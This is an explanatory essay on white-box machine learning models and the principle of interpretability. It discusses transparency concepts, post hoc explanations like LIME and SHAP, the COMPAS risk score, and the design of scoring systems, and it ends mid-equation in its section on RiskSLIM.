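# White-box machine learning models and the principle of interpretability

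## What counts as a white-box model

A white-box model is a machine learning model that a person can inspect and follow from input to output. It is also called a glass-box, transparent or inherently interpretable model. Its opposite is a black-box model, which people cannot follow because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. The difference matters commercially in credit scoring, for example. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the American firm FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason in its own technical report. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of facts about a borrower into a probability.

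A machine learning model is a procedure that turns known facts about a case into a prediction. A computer fits the procedure to past cases instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The known facts are called features, and the value the model should predict is called the target. For example, scikit-learn's *Toy datasets*, part of the documentation of a Python library for machine learning, describes a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The features are ten measurements for each patient (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood values), and the target is a number for how far the disease had progressed a year later.

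Developers fit a model on one part of the records, the training data, and score it on the rest, the test data, because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. *Interpretable AI* (Thampi, 2022), a book for practitioners, uses these records in an exercise about an imaginary clinic, and an extract on the website TOPBOTS gives the test results. Predicting the median progression for every patient gave an average error of 62.2 points, compared with 42.8 for linear regression and 48.6 for a decision tree. The tree seemed to have overfitted, meaning that it had learned chance patterns in the training patients that did not recur in the test patients.

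Average error suits numerical targets. For yes-or-no targets, a common score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the clinic only wants to know whose disease will worsen sharply. The test data include two patients who did worsen, with predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three who did not, with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model correctly ranks five of the six possible pairs of a patient who worsened and one who did not, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC also depends on who is in the test data. Adding four plainly healthy patients with predicted risks of 0.05 raises it to 13/14, or about 0.93, with no change to the model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention an AUC from fertility medicine that was similarly inflated by "obvious" cases.

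### The principle and its three textbook forms

TechTarget's *The white-box model approach aims for interpretable AI*, an account of Thampi's book, states the principle of interpretability as a rule for developers. A model's developers and intended users should "know exactly how the inputs and inner workings achieve outputs". This rule is demanding because a rough idea of which features mattered is not enough, and a model that only its developer can understand does not meet it.

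Manning's book chapter *White-box models* presents three kinds of model as inherently transparent. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A generalized additive model (GAM) also adds up one contribution per feature, but takes each contribution from a curve. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions until it reaches a prediction. The philosopher Räz, in *ML interpretability*, counts linear models and decision trees as highly interpretable but finds that GAMs keep only some degree of interpretability. A model's form also doesn't determine how well it predicts. TechTarget ranks decision trees above linear regression for predictive power, but on the diabetes records the tree did worse.

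### Three senses of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency, and a model can be transparent in one sense but not another. Calling a model's form "inherently" transparent therefore leaves unclear which sense is meant.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Linear regression on the diabetes data passes easily, since its ten multiplications and ten additions take a few minutes with a calculator. The GAM in Thampi's exercise is harder to classify. His code allows up to 35 pieces for each of nine curves, so the model can have more than 300 weights, too many to work through by hand. A doctor could still read ten values off ten graphs and add them, but whether that counts depends on how strictly one interprets "every calculation".

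Lipton noticed that a tree can be very large and still take only a few steps to make a prediction. A balanced tree with 4,096 leaves contains 4,095 questions, far too many to hold in mind, but any single patient passes through only twelve of them. The tree is therefore a white box for someone checking one prediction, but hardly one for someone asking what it does across all patients. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough that people can disagree about it only within several orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

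Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The diabetes model does worse here than it first appears, because a reader can see every multiplication and still draw the wrong medical conclusions. In the code that TOPBOTS printed, two of the blood features are named "Thyroid" and "Glaucoma", so a doctor would think the fitted model links thyroid function and an eye disease to the course of diabetes. But scikit-learn describes the "Thyroid" column as total cholesterol divided by HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and the "Glaucoma" column as possibly the logarithm of triglycerides, a blood fat. The extract also treats the target as a fasting glucose level, while scikit-learn describes it only as a measure of disease progression.

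Correct labels would not fix every problem with interpreting the weights. People usually read a linear weight as the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed. But this dataset also includes total cholesterol and HDL as features, and their ratio cannot change while both stay fixed, so this reading of the ratio's weight describes a change that no patient could have. Even the sign of a weight can depend on which other features are included. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

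Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" to refer to transparency in training. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error that training minimises and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning. The standard methods for growing decision trees are also weaker in this respect, even though the trees are readable, because they add one question at a time and do not search for the best tree overall.

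Later writers have changed the meaning of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to how a model produces its output, and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. Under that definition, a neural network with published weights nearly qualifies, since anyone can write down each of its operations. Developers who claim algorithmic transparency therefore have to say whether they mean training or prediction.

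Sources also disagree on whether one sense implies the others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats any simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not support this. A tree with three questions about columns named X1 and X2 is easy to simulate, but it is not decomposable because its parts have no clear meaning. Lipton also expects the senses to conflict in practice. To match a deep network, a linear model often needs heavily hand-engineered features, which make it less decomposable but leave it algorithmically transparent.

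### Constraint, complexity and secrecy

Lipton's senses are tests for a finished model, while Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from how developers build one. She holds that interpretability differs from field to field, so there can be no all-purpose definition, but that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people already know about the field. For example, a lender might require that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise, and a hospital might accept only a score with a few terms. Limiting the number of pixels would be pointless for photographs, so they need a different kind of constraint.

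Rudin and colleagues turn this into a general recipe. Among the models of a chosen class, the computer looks for the one that minimises

average loss on the training data + C × interpretability penalty,

subject to any fixed interpretability constraints. The loss measures prediction error. The penalty might count the leaves of a tree, and C sets how much extra error the developer will accept for a smaller one. They caution that a solution need not be readable enough to use, so somebody still has to look at what comes out. Rudin also allows for a spectrum. At one end a person understands how all the features act jointly; at the other the model obeys a single light restriction, such as always rising with one feature. A model of the lightly restricted sort meets her definition in part, but it is a long way from letting a user know "exactly" how inputs become outputs.

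She defines a black box more simply, as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her example of a model that is a black box only because it is secret is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if the company released it. That judgment may be a little generous, since COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, and a sum that long is hard for a person to simulate. But defendants can't check the score today because it is a trade secret.

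Publishing a model removes secrecy, but the model may still be too complex to understand. When a company releases the weights or code of a large neural network, outsiders can inspect every number in it without being able to follow how it reaches a prediction. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that a single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, and says a human has no chance of tracing the path from input to output. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, report that some participants at a roundtable disliked the term "black box", arguing that every model is interpretable in principle, given enough expertise and information. That may be true in principle, but doctors and loan officers have limited time to interpret a model.

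The term "white-box" can cause confusion because software testing and computer security use it to describe access. In software testing, white-box tests are those an engineer writes with the source code in view. In computer security, a white-box attack is one by somebody who has the system's internals, such as a network's weights. A security team can therefore have white-box access to a model that is a black box in the sense used here. "Transparency" is also ambiguous. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates definitions from thirteen works. In one of these, by Berente and colleagues, transparency refers only to an owner's willingness to disclose, while interpretability depends on who is reading.

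### How far the label stretches

A white-box model can become unreadable if it grows too large. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about very large collections of simple rules. Developers who want to keep a model readable limit its size in advance. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

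*Methods Overview* distinguishes models that are interpretable as a whole, models with interpretable parts, and models whose individual predictions are interpretable. A regression with hundreds of features still has coefficients that a person can read one at a time, and a decision tree with 4,096 leaves still gives a short list of conditions for any one prediction. The chapter would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very sparse linear models and very short trees, if the label applies to any model. By that standard, many models that people call white boxes are only partly interpretable.

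There is no agreed limit on how many features, terms or rules a white-box model can have. Rudin gives a reason to value sparsity, or keeping these few, by citing the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. This is only a rough guide. Ordish and Hall warn that complexity is a poor measure of comprehensibility, and that experiments in which users found trees and rules comprehensible recorded the users' impressions without testing their understanding. They also cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell's point that technical illiteracy is a source of opacity, alongside secrecy and complexity. A statistician may understand a model with ten coefficients that a patient cannot. The white-box label is therefore incomplete without a statement of who can read the model and at what scope.

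### Explaining a black box afterwards

Many developers keep a black-box model and use a separate method after training to explain its output. This is called a post hoc explanation, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computes. The two most discussed methods usually explain one prediction at a time.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, approximates a black-box model near a single case with a simpler model. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by removing some of the words from a text, and collects the black box's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to these predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against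 it, but this explanation holds only for that patient and very similar ones.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes the difference between a model's average prediction and its prediction for one case and divides it among the features. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20%. Knowing only a patient's body mass index moves the prediction to 30%, knowing only their blood pressure moves it to 24%, and knowing both moves it to 40%. Body mass index adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 13. Blood pressure adds 4 or 10, which averages to 7. Together the two values account for the full 20-point difference. With more features, SHAP averages over all possible orders, which takes a lot of computation, so in practice software approximates the result.

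Much of this is unnecessary for a white-box model. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP credit is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average, which anyone could read off the formula. *Methods Overview* takes this as a sign that the two approaches are not sharply distinct. They do remain distinct for real black boxes. Rudin observes that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box redundant, so a post hoc explanation of one always leaves something out or gets something wrong.

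### Developers, users and affected people

What people need to know about a model depends on their task. Developers need to know the most, including the training procedure, the whole model and the meaning of every feature, because they must find faults before anyone relies on the predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model that used this number would score well in tests but fail in the clinic. A developer who sees the number listed among the reasons for a prediction can catch the mistake immediately.

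A user is someone who acts on a prediction, such as the doctor who chooses a treatment plan in Thampi's exercise. Users need to see which measurements drove the prediction and, equally, which facts the model ignores, but they can often do without the mathematics of training. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. She suspects that many judges do not know of this omission, which a published formula would have made plain. The form of the explanation also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while lay people may be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

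The people a prediction is about, such as patients or loan applicants, seldom choose the model and may never see it. They can use a statement of the facts that counted in their own case, specific enough to check against their records. Lipton adds that an explanation is useful to them only if it rests on claims that could turn out false, and if they can dispute those claims and have the decision changed. A white-box model can supply the claims, but the institution that uses it has to provide a way to dispute them. Lipton found in 2016 that little of the published work on interpretability addressed this.

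## Deciding whether a task calls for a white-box model

A white-box model usually takes more work to build than a black box. Rudin, who argues for white-box models in high-stakes decisions, concedes that developers must first settle what interpretability means in their field, then prepare suitable features and often solve a hard optimisation problem. So anyone applying the principle of interpretability needs to argue that the extra work is worthwhile for the task.

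The argument for using a white-box model has three premises. First, for some tasks, good test scores are not enough to show that a model is fit to use, so someone must also examine how it works. Second, post hoc explanations are not reliable enough for that examination. Third, developers can usually build a white-box model that predicts about as well as a black box, at least from tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, with each column representing a meaningful feature. The third premise can be tested by measurement. The first two rest on reasoning that can be checked step by step, and parts of it are weaker than they look.

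### When test scores are not enough

Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They argue that a system can go unexplained if its bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance can qualify only through such testing, since its mistakes can kill, so high stakes alone do not make interpretability necessary.

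Doshi-Velez and Kim argue in "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, when the objective the computer optimises leaves out something people care about. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and plan accordingly, but they cannot do this for a consideration that nobody wrote into the objective.

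One example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Suppose a strong drug lowers cholesterol by 40 points in patients who take it, but only half of them do, while a milder drug lowers it by 30 points and nine in ten take it. Across all patients, the strong drug lowers cholesterol by 20 points on average and the milder one by 27. A system trained only on patients who finished their treatment would recommend the strong drug, and it would score well on test data from the same kind of patient. A doctor who could read the model might notice that it leaves out side effects and adherence.

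Doshi-Velez and Kim find similar gaps elsewhere. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness completely, or may not have thought of every bias in the data. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can also conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument does not fully establish the principle of interpretability. They call explanation one of the ways to make gaps in a problem's formalization visible, and their definition of interpretability covers post hoc explanations as well as readable models. Even if somebody must understand a model, a further argument is needed to conclude that it should be a white-box model, and Rudin provides one.

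### Testing the fidelity argument

Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box redundant, so any explanation of a black box that people still need must be inaccurate in some cases.

Strictly, this applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true without being able to replace the model. Rudin mentions a lender who tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The lender can confirm this by running the black box again with the lower figure. The statement is true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin objects, however, that the smallest change needed to qualify may differ from person to person for reasons outside the lender's database.

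Cynthia Rudin imagines an explanation of a whole black-box model that agrees with the model 90% of the time. Because the explanation is wrong the other 10% of the time, she concludes that nobody can trust either the explanation or the black box.

If the lender has 1,000 applicants, the two models disagree about 100 of them. The lender can find those 100 by running both models, and can withhold the explanation for each. A worse problem is that 90% agreement may mean very little. If the black box refuses 100 of the 1,000 applicants, the rule "approve everybody" agrees with it 90% of the time but accounts for none of the refusals, which are the decisions people most want explained.

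An explanation can also be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Doctors rely on imperfect blood tests because they know roughly how often the tests fail and can order another. Similarly, a developer looking for faults can use an explanation that is right 90% of the time as a source of leads to check. But an applicant gets only one explanation and has no second test, so she cannot trust one that is sometimes wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) makes the more careful claim that an explanation loses trust if it differs from the black box "often enough". It adds that explanations are sometimes useful, since one can reveal that a neural network misclassified an object because it relied on the wrong part of the image.

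A bad explanation does not by itself discredit a black-box model. The explanation does not change the model's predictions, and people can still compare them with what later happened. But people lose assurance about everything the outcomes don't cover, such as whether the model omits a relevant consideration or uses a forbidden feature.

### COMPAS and the wrong reasons

The most damaging errors occur when the explanation and the black box agree. In a hypothetical example, a secret score marks everyone with three or more prior arrests as high-risk. Among 200 defendants, 90 of the 100 in group A have that many arrests, as do 10 of the 100 in group B. An analyst who cannot see the rule proposes that the score marks group A as high-risk and group B as low-risk. This explanation matches the score for 180 of the 200 defendants, or 90%, but its reason is wrong for all 200 because the score does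 not use group membership.

Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, the secret risk score that American courts use. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get higher scores, after controlling for prior crimes, future recidivism, age and gender. The figure was 77% for the separate violent crime score. ProPublica reported that its test had isolated the effect of race from these other factors, but Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed this. The test was a regression, in effect a linear approximation of COMPAS using the features ProPublica could obtain for defendants in Broward County, Florida.

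Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of the real COMPAS formula. They reasoned that at most ages the data would include somebody with the lowest possible risk on everything else, such as a person arrested for the first time. The lowest score at each age should then show what age alone contributes. COMPAS's documentation describes a weighted sum, so these lowest scores should have fallen along a straight line, but they followed a bent one. The raw score dropped by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, 0.032 a year until about 50, and 0.021 a year after that.

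Because the relationship between age and the COMPAS score is curved, a regression that uses a straight line for age will misjudge the score at some ages. Black defendants in the Florida data were on the whole younger than white defendants, so adding race can improve the regression's fit by correcting these errors, even if COMPAS itself never uses race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and predicted the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. For the general score, the typical error of boosted decision trees was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it, and three other methods showed similarly small differences. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

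Their own analysis is also a reconstruction from outside, and they say only COMPAS's designers can verify it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. COMPAS may still depend on answers related to race, since one question asks how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage.

ProPublica also reported that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as a higher risk of violent reoffending. That figure compares scores with outcomes and does not depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues object to it on other grounds, because it does not account for age or criminal history, and a model that used only age would look just as unfair by the same measure.

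The COMPAS case is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. A bank that owns a neural network can change only an applicant's recorded sex and see whether the prediction changes. Nobody outside Northpointe could do this with COMPAS. The lesson about correlated features still applies to any approximation that an analyst fits to past predictions, but a model's owner has better tools than ProPublica had.

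Secrecy also hides mistakes in the data. If each of COMPAS's 137 variables has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about three in four defendants will have at least one error on file. Glenn Rodríguez lost a parole decision after a mistake on his COMPAS form, and could not get it changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. With a published formula, he could have calculated its effect. A published formula doesn't prevent data entry mistakes, though. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant murdered a bystander after his release.

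### Proven accuracy as a substitute

The best case for doing without interpretability comes from medicine. Several authors have suggested that putting interpretability first there may reduce accuracy and amount to a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) is a reply to that charge.

The case against requiring white-box models rests partly on medical history. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium for decades although its effect on mood remains poorly understood. Surgeons had a clear theory for radical mastectomy, that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. Since a plausible theory can mislead doctors while an unexplained drug works, the argument goes, careful testing deserves more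 weight than understanding. A hospital would harm patients if it picked a readable model that missed more tumours than a black box would.

On this view, a hospital should use a black box only for the specific task on which it has been tested, and a high test score alone is not enough. The testing should cover data from several settings and include trials that compare the model's effects on patients with those of current practice. The hospital should also keep checking the model's accuracy after adopting it.

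Testing of that kind addresses much of the concern about incomplete objectives. The cholesterol system above would do badly in a trial that counted heart attacks among everyone prescribed a drug, because the count would include patients who stopped taking the strong drug. The trial would reveal the omission without anyone reading the model. But such testing requires a measurable outcome and enough time to observe it. It also gives no reason to choose a black box when a white-box model does equally well.

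Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, also challenges the principle, arguing that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem itself, they overlook other ways of achieving those aims, so she would rather discuss the aims directly.

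COMPAS shows how useful Krishnan's advice is. Someone worried about unequal error rates needs scores and outcomes, which ProPublica had, but not the formula. Rodríguez needed to know whether one wrong entry had changed his score, so he needed the formula or at least a recalculation. The advice works less well when nobody can name the goal in advance. An auditor can measure a bias that somebody has thought of, but Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that developers often haven't thought of the one that matters. Reading a model can reveal problems nobody anticipated, though it isn't guaranteed to.

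### What explanations lose when they have to predict

Selbæk and Hammer (September 2026) provide quantitative evidence on the dispute in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that an accurate account of what each feature does in a model should be enough to work out what the model will predict. To test an explanation, they add up the effects it gives to the feature values and compare the total with the black box's prediction on new data. They fit only an overall level, so the result reflects what was in the explanation.

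Selbæk and Hammer tried this with four explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot shows what the average prediction would be if every case had a given value of one feature. SHAP and LIME explain single cases, so the researchers averaged their results over cases with similar feature values to get a curve for each feature. They used 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four families of black box: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated each test on 20 random splits of the data.

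Eight of the real datasets had yes-or-no targets, including heart disease, diabetes, spam and wine quality. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917 on these datasets. An additive model made of smooth curves, fitted directly to the outcomes, averaged 0.900, and a plain linear model averaged 0.883. The predictor the researchers rebuilt from SHAP averaged 0.895, and the one they rebuilt from LIME averaged 0.845.

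Selbæk and Hammer mention Rudin's position and say their results "lean the other way". Their readable model was somewhat less accurate than the black box, and the SHAP explanations carried almost as much information about the outcome as the readable model did. Keeping the black box and adding SHAP therefore gives better predictions and loses little of what the readable model would have shown. Selbæk and Hammer also prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model.

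The result is a fair challenge to the claim that readable models perform as well as black boxes. An AUC gap of 0.017 means that out of 1,000 random pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black boxes rank about 17 more correctly. Whether that difference matters depends on the task.

It is much weaker as a defence of explanations. The AUC of 0.895 measures how well the rebuilt predictor ranks outcomes, and two models can rank outcomes about equally well while disagreeing about many individuals. Fidelity is the better measure. Averaged over all 13 real datasets, the SHAP predictor reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions and the LIME predictor 54%. LIME's figure rose to 76% when the researchers rescaled its curves, but the explanations still left out a fifth or more of the variation.

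Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining accuracy advantage to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A sum of single-feature curves cannot show interactions, so a user who keeps the black box for its extra accuracy gets an explanation that omits the source of that accuracy, much as one would expect from Rudin's fidelity argument.

The choice of data further limits the comparison. None of the datasets concerns bail, and the researchers excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values. They also removed a dataset on which the partial dependence reconstruction of a single model failed so badly that it dominated the averages. They report this openly, and it is reasonable in a study of average performance, but a hospital or court would want to know about that kind of failure. Selbæk and Hammer say that the debate depends on auditing,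 recourse and the ability to contest decisions, which a fidelity score does not measure. Their test also does not measure whether a person could understand the explanation.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have a commercial reason to keep models closed. If anyone can copy a formula, a company can't charge for each prediction, and without that income it might never fund the research. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as the product of years of sociological work and think it reasonable to protect such an investment.

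They reply that courts no longer need the investment. Researchers can build models that predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, including one with only three rules, and academics have been willing to do such work at no cost to the justice system. Where development does need money, Rudin suggests that a funder could pay the creator a lump sum and publish the model. She also points out that secrecy weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because a wrong score harms the prisoner while the company keeps its fee. This argument is convincing for recidivism, where the data are simple and several groups have studied them, but less so where a company has to gather expensive data that nobody else will collect. Rudin accepts that a broad ban on black boxes could drive firms out of useful work.

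The other worry is that people will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a model open to gaming was probably badly designed. Raising one's credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy, so publishing the model does good. This argument holds when the features cause the outcome, as paying off debt does, but not when a feature is only a sign of the outcome and is easy to change. A spammer who can read a filter's weights will drop the words it penalizes and send the same advertisement. In such cases a firm can still build a readable model for its own staff and auditors and keep it from the public.

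### Criteria for a particular task

A developer can decide most cases by considering the stakes, the harm an unnoticed error could cause, what the features mean, and whether anyone can verify the model's performance in use.

Rudin and Carlson class handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes because mistakes there do no irreparable harm. They class decisions about bail and large loans as high-stakes. For low-stakes tasks, the developer can choose any model that predicts well and is cheap to run. A readable model may still be convenient, but the principle of interpretability gives little reason to require one.

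The choice of model should also take into account whether mistakes would be detected, because some serious ones never are. A lender finds out when a borrower defaults, but never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A defendant whom a judge wrongly keeps in jail cannot prove that he would have stayed out of trouble. In both cases, outcomes are recorded only for the people who received the loan or were released. Accuracy measured on those records cannot reveal mistakes about the others, so reading the model is one of the few ways to find them.

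A white-box model is worth reading when its features are meaningful. A loan officer can judge whether a model treats missed payments sensibly, but nobody can tell whether the weight on a single pixel makes sense. Rudin and Carlson advise developers with meaningful features to try several methods and, if they perform similarly, keep the simplest or most meaningful model. For raw images or sound, they accept that a neural network may be the right choice.

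Verification helps only if someone does it. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. Rudin reports that the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars and several other models showed dangerous pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency's free index was available for comparison. A black box used for a task like this needs a named person who compares its output with an independent measure and has the authority to switch it off.

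Bail decisions meet every condition for using a white-box model. The stakes are high, many errors stay hidden, the useful features are few and familiar, and courts learn the outcomes late and only for the people they release. A court should start with a readable model and require the seller of a black box to demonstrate a gain large enough to matter. Diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs also has high stakes, but the inputs are pixels and specialists can check the diagnoses, so an opaque model is defensible if it has done well in trials and the hospital keeps monitoring it.

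The choice is hardest when the stakes are high, the features are meaningful, a black box is more accurate, and the outcomes reliably become known, as in predicting which patients on a ward will deteriorate overnight. In such a case, the hospital should build both a white-box and a black-box model and have doctors review the patients on whom they disagree before deciding whether the black box's extra correct warnings justify using a model the doctors cannot read.

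## Building and reading additive models

Developers who want a white-box model for tabular data often start with an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate contributions, usually one for each feature. Rudin and colleagues describe scoring systems as a special kind of linear model, and linear models as a special kind of generalized additive model. In the more general forms, each contribution can have a more flexible shape, so the model can fit more patterns but the reader has more to take in.

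### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression predicts a number with the equation

prediction = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ... + bpxp,

where x1 to xp are the features and b1 to bp are their coefficients, or weights. The computer chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. The coefficient b1 is the change in the prediction when x1 rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. Its size depends on the unit. A coefficient of 2 per kilogram of body weight becomes 0.002 per gram, so readers can't rank features by their raw coefficients. Developers often put all features on a common scale first, which makes the ranking fairer, but a coefficient per standard deviation of blood pressure means little to most patients.

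For yes-or-no targets, logistic regression converts the same kind of sum, s, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^-s).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of -2 gives 12%. Training finds the coefficients that minimise the logistic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

A coefficient in logistic regression changes the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Adding 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds. Doubling the odds raises one patient's probability from 10% to 18% and another's from 50% to 67%, so the effect on the probability depends on the starting probability.

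The lasso shortens a linear model by adding an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to a constant γ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In linear regression with independent features on a common scale, this penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, a coefficient of 5.3 becomes 4.8, and one of 0.31 becomes 0, so its feature drops out of the model. Ridge regression penalizes squared coefficients instead, which shrinks them all by the same proportion. It might halve these two, to 2.65 and 0.155, and both features would stay in the model.

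The lasso also distorts the coefficients it keeps. To get a very short model, the developer has to set a large penalty, which shrinks the important coefficients along with the rest. Rudin and colleagues warn that lasso models get worse as they become very sparse. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to select features, then refit the model without the penalty.

Linear models work well when each feature's effect is roughly a straight line. They do badly when both low and high values are dangerous, as with blood pressure, because a single coefficient can only make predicted risk rise or fall across the whole range.

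### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model with few terms and small whole-number coefficients, called points. Rudin traces the form to Burgess's 1928 criminological model, which gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone who read the model could see its prejudices. Doctors use hundreds of scoring systems today because they can add up the points without a computer. Lenders use a similar model, the binned logistic scorecard, which divides features such as income into ranges. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), these scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending.

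Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its coefficients is the obvious way to build a scoring system, but it can fail. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on down to 0.05. Rounding leaves 5 and 6 and turns the rest into zeros. Each of the small coefficients mattered little, but together they may have carried much of the information.

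Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, compared several kinds of rounding with their own method, RiskSLIM. One of their six datasets covers 22,530 released prisoners, with 48 features and a record of whether each person was arrested again. They allowed each model at most five features. They measured AUC and calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of people with that score who were arrested again.

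| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Round each coefficient | 0.555 | 7.3% |
| Scale up so the largest is 5, then round | 0.692 | 24.2% |
| Replace each coefficient with 1 or -1 | 0.698 | 21.8% |
| Round 1,100 regressions, adjust each, keep the best | 0.676 | 1.4% |
| RiskSLIM | 0.699 | 2.4% |

Plain rounding left only one feature in the model. The next two methods ranked people almost as well as RiskSLIM but gave badly wrong probabilities, largely because they scaled up the coefficients. If a model's largest coefficient is 1, multiplying every term by five turns a sum of 1, or a 73% risk, into a sum of 5, or 99%. A developer can correct some of this error by recalculating the risk for each score from the data. But Ustun and Rudin point out that this recalibration can't restore lost features or fix a score for which the observed risk sometimes falls as the points rise.

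The fourth method did much better, so rounding can work. It had the lowest calibration error on the prisoner data, and it matched RiskSLIM on both measures on a telemarketing dataset. Rounding works poorly when it is applied to a single regression without checking how it affects the loss.

RiskSLIM avoids rounding by searching for whole-number points directly. It minimises

average logistic loss + C × number of features used,

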